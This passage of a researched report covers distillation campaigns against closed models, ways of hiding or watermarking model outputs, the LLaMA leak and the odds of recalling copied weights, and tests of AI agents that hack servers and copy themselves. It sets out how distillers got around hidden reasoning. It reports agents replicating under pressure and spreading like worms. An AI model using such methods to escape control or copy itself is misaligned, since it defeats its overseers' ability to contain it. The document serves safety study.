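3. The developer discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
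4. The student trains on the remaining answers, learning to predict them one token at a time.

In the last step, the student receives a penalty of −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the teacher's token. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and 0.1 for a probability of 90 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty.

Controls that look for a weights file don't detect this copying, because the teacher's weights never move and the student has its own. Encryption doesn't prevent it either, since customers must be able to read the teacher's answers.

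One million answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens, or about 4 GB of text. A 1 TB weights file is about 250 times larger. If a developer capped outgoing data at 1 TB per day, the answers would use about 0.4% of one day's cap.

Real campaigns can be much larger. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that two campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be 0.6 to 1.6 TB, about as much as the weights file. For comparison, he and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens of such text to fine-tune their open model Olmo 3.

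### The accusations

Just Security quotes OpenAI as telling a US House committee, in writing on February 12, 2026, that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had hidden their access behind other companies' routing services. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI added that Chinese companies had moved on from copying reasoning to more elaborate methods, including generating and cleaning large amounts of training data.

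Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
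|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 23 | Over 150,000 | No separate figure |
| Moonshot | Before February 23 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before February 23 | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
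| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, but some of the increase since February may come from better detection. Not every exchange became training data, since Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic had already reported part of the Alibaba campaign in a letter to lawmakers. Lawfare gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. These figures overlap with the later total.

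Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies. One of these customers was probably linked to the Chinese military and uploaded surveillance data. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company.

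Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

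Anthropic did not publish the logs behind these conclusions, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. There is independent evidence that the practice is widespread, but not of how many accounts were involved. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found companies and universities using American models to create training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

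### Replies and government action

The Chinese Embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation "pure slander," according to PC Gamer. In July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. That could be true even if Moonshot collected Claude's answers.

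Critics also point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data. However, Moonshot publishes its weights, while Anthropic forbids using Claude this way.

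The US government has so far mostly issued warnings:

- In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" and offered to share information with AI companies. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, according to TechRadar.
- On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting.
- On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. These were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

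*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not blacklisted any of the companies over distillation. Fear of distillation may also have contributed to the June order against Anthropic, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

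### What a student learns

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested separately whether a student model learns facts and whether it learns skills from a teacher. The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorize. The student knew 20 tables and could work through a chain of lookups, each using the result of the one before. One teacher knew five more tables. Another could solve branching problems, which require keeping several results and combining them later. In the control, the teacher knew no more than the student. The results in the table are averages for four models with up to 7 billion parameters.

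| Test after distillation | Control | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Branching problems of a new shape | 0.7 percent | 79.1 percent |
| Single lookups in the five new tables | 0.03 percent | 13.1 percent |

The student models learned the skill well but few of the facts. On real tests, their math scores rose by 6.5 percentage points, but their recall of recent facts did not improve.

This result depends on how the student trains. In Tang and Yang's main experiment, the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for every token. Training then reduced the "reverse" KL divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

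reverse KL = Σ *p*_student ln(*p*_student / *p*_teacher)

A correct token that the student considers nearly impossible has little weight in this sum, so the student is slow to learn it. The forward version swaps the two models:

forward KL = Σ *p*_teacher ln(*p*_teacher / *p*_student)

Here the same mistake carries a large penalty, and many more facts transferred. Someone who copies a closed model usually has only the text it produces. Training on that text with the −ln *p* penalty is, on average, equivalent to reducing the forward KL. Copied answers can therefore teach facts, but mainly the facts that appear in them, so a developer who wants the teacher's knowledge of chemistry has to ask it about chemistry.

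General problem-solving methods carry over more easily. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the model's earlier training already covered the relevant facts and distillation improves its reasoning about them. Anthropic also says Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the distilled model, but it has published no figures for either finding.

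Other experiments suggest that students mainly pick up a way of reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that students trained on correct solutions and students trained on incorrect ones processed math problems in very similar ways internally. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), standard distillation late in training improved reasoning but left factual recall worse than ordinary training did.

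A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own model line produced a much better student than a more accurate 14-billion-parameter teacher from another line. That experiment also used the teacher's probabilities, so the result may not apply fully to copied text.

### Distillation or independent progress

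Two models can perform similarly because one learned from the other, or because their developers used similar methods, data and published research. Some Chinese models produce answers that identify them as Claude. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text. These answers show that the text was in the training data, but not how much it improved the models.

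Lambert thinks distillation is most useful for getting a model started in a new area. After that, developers still need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives a score. He expects distillation to matter less as this stage grows. He also argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have contributed much to Kimi K3.

A Chinese developer that describes using distillation may be distilling its own models rather than American ones. For example, Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trained separate versions of its V4 model for different subjects and then distilled them into one.

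If stolen answers were important, blocking them should slow the companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better defenses against distillation. That same week, however, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

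The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Distillation probably saved them time in the later stages of training, but it can't explain all their progress, because they also had to build large models capable of learning from the answers.

### Identity checks, usage limits and linked accounts

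Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. These checks make fake accounts more expensive but are less useful against people using real customers' stolen credentials. They also require honest users to hand over personal documents. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts the checks stop or how many honest users they block.

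Usage limits work only if each account sends many requests. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made about 850 requests per account per day. Moonshot's ten-day episode averaged fewer than six. A limit of 100 per day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts for the same traffic, but wouldn't have affected Moonshot. Honest programmers who use AI agents can easily exceed 100 requests a day.

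Detecting groups of accounts is more promising, because accounts that look harmless alone may share payment methods, be active at the same times or ask nearly identical questions. But proxy services mix requests meant to copy a model with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

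Detectors can also flag many honest customers by mistake. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts. It would flag 900 fraudulent accounts and nearly 10,000 honest ones. A provider therefore needs further evidence before it bans anyone.

### Changing or hiding the answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how well a provider can protect a model by altering its answers. The teacher was an open model with 14 billion parameters. A related model with 7 billion parameters, the student, trained on 10,000 of its answers. The table shows scores on 500 math problems, where differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. The right-hand column shows what ordinary users would get, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

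| What the provider sends | Student's score | Score for users |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 67.8 percent | 78.4 percent |
| Heavily paraphrased answers | 69.4 percent | 72.2 percent |
| Wrong answers 30 percent of the time | 66.6 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Final answers without the working | 31.4 percent | 12.6 percent |

Only removing the working made a large difference, and it didn't reduce the student's programming score. The drop to 12.6 percent for users is surprising, because the teacher had already solved the problems before the filter removed its working. The filter probably also lost or damaged many correct answers. If so, the student trained on some damaged answers, and the experiment exaggerates both the protection and the harm to users.

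Commercial providers can hide a model's reasoning more carefully. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which doesn't change the final answer but makes it harder for users to check how Claude reached it. Alibaba got around such measures by instructing Claude to write out its reasoning in its answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

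Anthropic responded with Fable 5.1, which stops new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning. This also somewhat limits honest developers who edit conversations, for example to shorten a long session.

Strong protection on one model can also push copiers toward another. Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

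A provider could instead rewrite the reasoning so that people can still read it but a student learns less from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that this lowered students' scores. The method worked only when the teacher first reasoned normally and a second step rewrote the result. When the researchers told the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning, students scored within 3 percent of normal.

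### Marking the answers

A provider can also watermark its text by slightly favoring certain words in a secret pattern. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a student model picks up traces of the pattern, and that a statistical test can detect them even if only a small part of the student's training text was watermarked. Watermarking could provide the evidence of copying that outsiders currently lack, though it doesn't prevent copying. Testing is easiest with open-weight models, since anyone can download them and generate as much text as the test needs.

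Watermarks could also expose developers who buy saved conversations, as SenseTime did, without opening an account. But users post AI-written text online, so a developer who trains on public web pages may pick up the watermark by accident. A faint trace would therefore not prove that anyone had copied the model on purpose.

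## Recalling a model after it has been copied

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two closed models for every customer within hours. A developer can't do this with weights that are already on other people's machines. Recalling them means finding and deleting every copy, including any that people have renamed, compressed or trained further. Meta tried to remove copies of a leaked model in 2023.

### The LLaMA leak

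On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 236 GB, which takes a little over five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s.

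The link used BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which people who download a file also send it to others. The software splits the file into pieces and checks each piece against a hash, so users can collect pieces from strangers without worrying about tampering. No central server needs to hold the file. If 4chan had deleted the post, people could have posted the link elsewhere, and the download would have kept working as long as the connected users had all the pieces between them. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easily available through various torrents. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page.

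Users also put copies on ordinary websites, where Meta could ask for their removal. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. Other users had copied the repository with GitHub's "fork" function, which records where each copy came from. Meta said that all or most of these forks infringed its rights too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. On Hugging Face, osanseviero posted a staff notice, *Legal issue(s)*, telling a page's owner that Meta had requested the page's removal and inviting both sides to comment in public.

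The notices probably made LLaMA harder to find by accident, but they had no effect on torrents or private disks. In October 2026, more than three and a half years after the leak, the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still linked to a Hugging Face copy of the largest LLaMA model, hosted under an account called "huggyllama" rather than Meta's own.

Meta soon began publishing its weights deliberately. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a license that allowed most commercial use, and the much larger Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, a year later. It is unclear whether the leak influenced the decision to publish, but it had made Meta's approval process for the first model fairly pointless, because anyone Meta turned down could download the weights by torrent.

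### How far one model family has spread

Alibaba's Qwen is now the most downloaded family of open-weight models. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares the different totals given by Alibaba and Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* gives the period Alibaba's total covers.

| August 2026 | Hugging Face's count | Alibaba's figure |
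|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 2,045 million since January | More than 3 billion in six months |
| Models that others derived from Qwen | 151,448 | More than 300,000 |

Some of the difference may arise because Hugging Face counts only activity on its own site, while Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope. Hugging Face's count of derived models had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's autumn report. This fits the 180 to 210 new repositories per day that Constellation Research quotes from the August report. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Qwen's share of newly derived models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

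Download counts don't show how many lasting copies of a model exist. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or automated program can account for many downloads. The site also can't count copies that people pass on by torrent or over a company network. Nobody knows how many independent copies of a popular model exist, but there are probably more than 10,000. One Qwen model from August 2026 received nearly 19,000 likes on Hugging Face in under three months.

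Many people don't download the developer's own files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face were of fine-tuned models, 16 percent of models with further general training, and 4 percent of compressed versions. *Darwin Family* (2026), which covers a much smaller group of models, lists about 33,000 downloads of the official files and 63,600 of versions that other people had uploaded, many of them compressed. If the developers had deleted their files, the sources of about two-thirds of those downloads would still have been online.

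These altered versions no longer match the original's hash, so a host trying to remove them all would have to rely on the labels users give their uploads or compare the weights directly. Hugging Face now has more than 3 million public models, so comparing every one would be a large job.

### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose there are *n* independent copies of a model and someone removes each one with probability *r*. Then

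chance that no copy survives = *r*ⁿ

If there are 10,000 copies and *r* is 99.9 percent, the chance is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 percent. On average, ten copies survive.

| Independent copies | Each removed with 99 percent probability | 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 37 percent | 90 percent |
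| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005 percent | 37 percent |

To have a 95 percent chance of deleting all 10,000 copies, a recall could have at most about a 1 in 195,000 chance of missing each copy, which is far lower than any takedown campaign achieves.

The formula assumes that the copies are independent, but they often aren't. GitHub removed the 403 repositories after one notice because it knew they were linked. Hosting is also very concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 percent of those on the site, accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

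Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 copies are on one site, which has a 99.9 percent chance of removing them all at once. Each of the other 100 has the same chance of being removed, independently of the rest. Full removal now takes 101 independent removals instead of 10,000, so the chance that no copy survives rises from 0.005 percent to 90 percent.

But that is much too optimistic for the other 100 copies, which may be on private disks that nobody else knows about. If searchers have a 50 percent chance of finding each private copy, even ten such copies reduce the chance of a complete recall to about 0.1 percent. Central hosting makes most copies easy to remove but hardly helps with the private ones.

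Several copies can also survive for the same reason, such as a country that has them refusing to cooperate. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, the chance of recalling every copy is at most 80 percent, however good the search is elsewhere.

A partial recall can still be worthwhile, because someone who is merely curious about a model may give up after finding a few dead links. But a criminal group that is prepared to search needs only one of the ten surviving copies, and can upload it again. If the number of copies then doubled every week from that one, there would be 10,000 again in just over 13 weeks.

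### A ban on DeepSeek and a report on Chinese models

Governments have mostly tried to control who uses a foreign model, not to delete it. A US Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. With that order in place, DeepSeek's models were still available on Hugging Face at the end of November 2026 and were among the most popular there, 凤凰网 reported.

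Two Republican House committee chairmen want to extend that approach to other Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibit buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. They also want the US to develop competitive open-weight models.

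The report followed a seven-month investigation that looked closely at three American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash has approved and deployed several Chinese model families. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when used through an API.

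In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Garbarino and Moolenaar caution that such data could "drastically understate" how common the models are, because companies can also run them on their own servers without paying anyone. Such private use would also make a broader ban hard to enforce, because officials can ask a federal contractor which models it uses but have no comparable way to find every small company running a Chinese model on a server in its office.

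Uren finds the report vague about the security risks. Garbarino and Moolenaar warn that normal tests may not detect problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any model, since nobody can reliably rule out a hidden backdoor. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted, checks the files' hashes and accepts only secure file formats, which are sensible precautions. A stronger argument for the recommendations is that a company that depends on one country's models could have a problem if the supply of new ones stops. According to TNW, Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Such limits could keep American companies from getting future versions, but the versions they have already downloaded would still work.

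### What can still be governed

Even when nobody can delete every copy, governments and developers can make a model harder to get, run or sell.

| Point of control | What is possible | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large hosts | Removing the original and known derived versions | Torrents, foreign sites and private disks |
| Cloud providers | Stopping them from running the model for customers | Companies with their own servers |
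| Commercial use | Suing over license terms, or banning the model from certain products | Anonymous and private users |
| Public procurement | Excluding the model from government systems and contracts | Everyone who doesn't work for the government |
| AI chips | Limiting who can buy enough hardware | Small models, and chips that people already own |

A US agency would need a suitable legal power to make hosts remove a model, since export rules generally don't cover published weights. Developers can use copyright claims, as Meta did, or their license terms. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. The license for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires companies above $10 billion to go through a security review. Most such terms have never been tested in court, and he says that rules about displaying a model's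 name have largely been ineffective. Licenses are most useful against large companies, which have money to lose and often have to tell their customers which models they use, and do little against criminals. If a developer has already released a model under a permissive license, such as the MIT license that DeepSeek uses, a new license can't take away the rights of people who already have the model.

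Hardware is a stronger limit for the largest models. Kimi K3's file fits on a portable drive, but the browser maker Mozilla recommends 64 or more AI chips to run it as a service, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Another widely used program needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla says the model is open, but most people who have it can't run it. Most users will therefore depend on a cloud provider, which a government can regulate.

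This advantage shrinks over time because smaller models improve. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Restricting chips can therefore delay wide use of a copied model, but a year later someone with a single good graphics card may be able to run a model that is just as capable.

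### How long before others catch up

Even if a developer kept its weights secret forever, others would eventually publish a model with similar abilities. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore roughly indicates how long containment lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with a single index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between their releases.

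| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, so the overall gap was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

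The gap is larger in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

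The measured gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. This may be because developers of open-weight models prepare them more heavily for the public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, Raschka's three-month figure may be too short for abilities that the usual tests don't measure.

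These gaps are also measured from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that developers may have had equally good models in private before then. A thief who stole a model before its release would be more than three months ahead of the published ones. The estimates also reflect current conditions, in which several well-funded companies publish their best weights and some of them train partly on closed models' answers. The gap could widen if those companies stopped publishing, or if providers got much better at preventing this kind of distillation.

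Recalling a model that is already open may not gain any time. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test called DeepSWE. If every copy of Kimi K3 disappeared, programmers and hackers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

The gap does give defenders time to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws in its products before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws. Six months is not long, especially for hospitals and small companies that are slow to install updates. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

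### Permanence as a benefit and a risk

People who favor open weights often value the same thing that makes recall impossible. AISI says a downloaded model gives users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw. Users can also run it without sending data to the developer, adapt it to specific tasks and use it for safety research that requires access to the weights. During Anthropic's June shutdown, a company that had built its service on Fable 5 had to stop offering it or find a replacement model. A company running Qwen on its own servers wouldn't have been affected by a similar order to Alibaba.

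Lambert adds that open models help science and education, and that some supporters don't trust any small group of companies or governments to control such a powerful technology. That last argument depends on copies being hard to delete, because a government that could reliably recall a model from criminals could also recall one from its critics.

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after publishing the weights. It can then release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. The safeguards built into open-weight models are also often weak. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again a few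 times.

How much risk a new release adds depends on what people can already download. Another model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 adds little, but the first model at a new level adds much more because other developers and defenders have had no time to see what it can do. A developer can reduce that risk by selling access to a model for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, it can watch for misuse, give software companies time to fix flaws, and still decide to keep the weights closed. The drawbacks are that users wait longer for their own copy and the developer may lose some of them to a competitor that publishes sooner.

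## Models that copy themselves across networks

People made all the copies in the LLaMA leak. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, could also make copies. It would have to get the weights, find a machine with enough computing power, install the model there and keep it running.

A person can leave a copied model on a disk in a drawer, where nobody will notice it. An agent can spread only while it is running, which takes memory, electricity and network traffic, so it leaves more traces. But lawsuits and prison sentences don't deter a program. The two kinds of copying can also overlap, since a criminal could start an agent and leave it to copy itself from machine to machine, as a computer worm does.

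### Tests of separate steps

In 2025 the UK's AISI published RepliBench, which tests 20 kinds of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20. The model had ten tries at each task, and one success was enough. This is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7 percent of single tries has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

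RepliBench also scored the steps separately, while a real agent would have to complete them in a row. An agent that succeeded at each of four steps half the time would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time.

The success rate AISI measured for AI models at self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Air and colleagues add that AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

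Other researchers did see agents copy themselves without direct instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put 21 agents into realistic work settings, and more than half tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers. This is weak evidence of self-preservation, because an agent that starts extra copies to handle a heavy workload may just be doing its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a harsher test, in which an automated process regularly shuts down services to free up resources. Surviving a search by people who want to remove every copy is much harder, and it is the least tested of the steps.

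### Palisade's end-to-end test

In May 2026 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence. Each run used two isolated software environments that behaved like separate computers. One held the model's weights, and the other ran a website with one deliberate security flaw. The agent received a single prompt instructing it to break into the second computer and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

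| Agent | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100 percent | 22 percent | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100 percent | 86 percent | 16 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97 percent | 97 percent | 81 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64 percent | 19 percent | 19 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 percent | 56 percent | 33 percent |

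The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude, a closed model, had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude results therefore show skill at hacking and installing a model, but to copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights and get them past any limits on outgoing data.

Breaking in was the easiest part, even for the oldest model. The improvement over nine months came from copying and installing, which are ordinary engineering tasks that developers want their models to do well. It would be hard to train a useful coding agent that lacked these skills.

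The percentages exclude runs in which the agent refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. But further training can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could make more copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India. It found a different flaw each time, and all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent of first steps, 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps. At those rates, an unattended three-step chain with one try at each step would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

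However, a worm can retry failed attacks. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a model that needs only one AI chip spread through an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept returning to difficult targets until one got in. If each attempt had a 19 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 88 percent of the time.

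The target was the largest simplification in Palisade's test. It had no firewall or intrusion detection, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, a step they did not test.

### How many machines could host a copy

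A 1 TB model needs at least thirteen 80 GB chips to hold its weights (1,000 / 80 = 12.5), and more memory to process text. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 per hour, so thirteen would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 per day. A company would probably notice if chips that expensive to rent stopped doing its work. An agent with stolen money could rent them instead, but the cloud provider would have an account to investigate. Investigators looking for copies of such a model could start with a fairly short list of data centers.

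| Model | Size of weights | Minimum hardware | Who might notice a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 1 TB | Thirteen 80 GB chips | Cloud providers and owners of large servers |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | Two 80 GB chips | Many more companies, universities and cloud providers |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | About 14 GB | A good laptop or gaming PC | The computer's owner, or its antivirus software |
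| 9 billion parameters at 4 bits | About 5 GB | An ordinary laptop | The same, if anyone is paying attention |

The 14 GB model would download to a laptop in about 18 minutes over a 100 Mbit/s connection. No cloud provider would see it running, and the laptop's owner might notice only a loud fan. Investigators would have to search millions of private computers instead of a few hundred data centers.

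Small models are usually less capable, but Qwen3.6-27B did better in Palisade's test than a model more than four times its size. Palisade ran it on an 80 GB chip, so it might do worse if someone compressed it to fit on a laptop.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied even cheaper hardware, such as poorly secured smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they combined them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

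Zhou and Freeman calculated in October that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They expected that soon afterward, small models might be able to spread by carrying their own weights with them.

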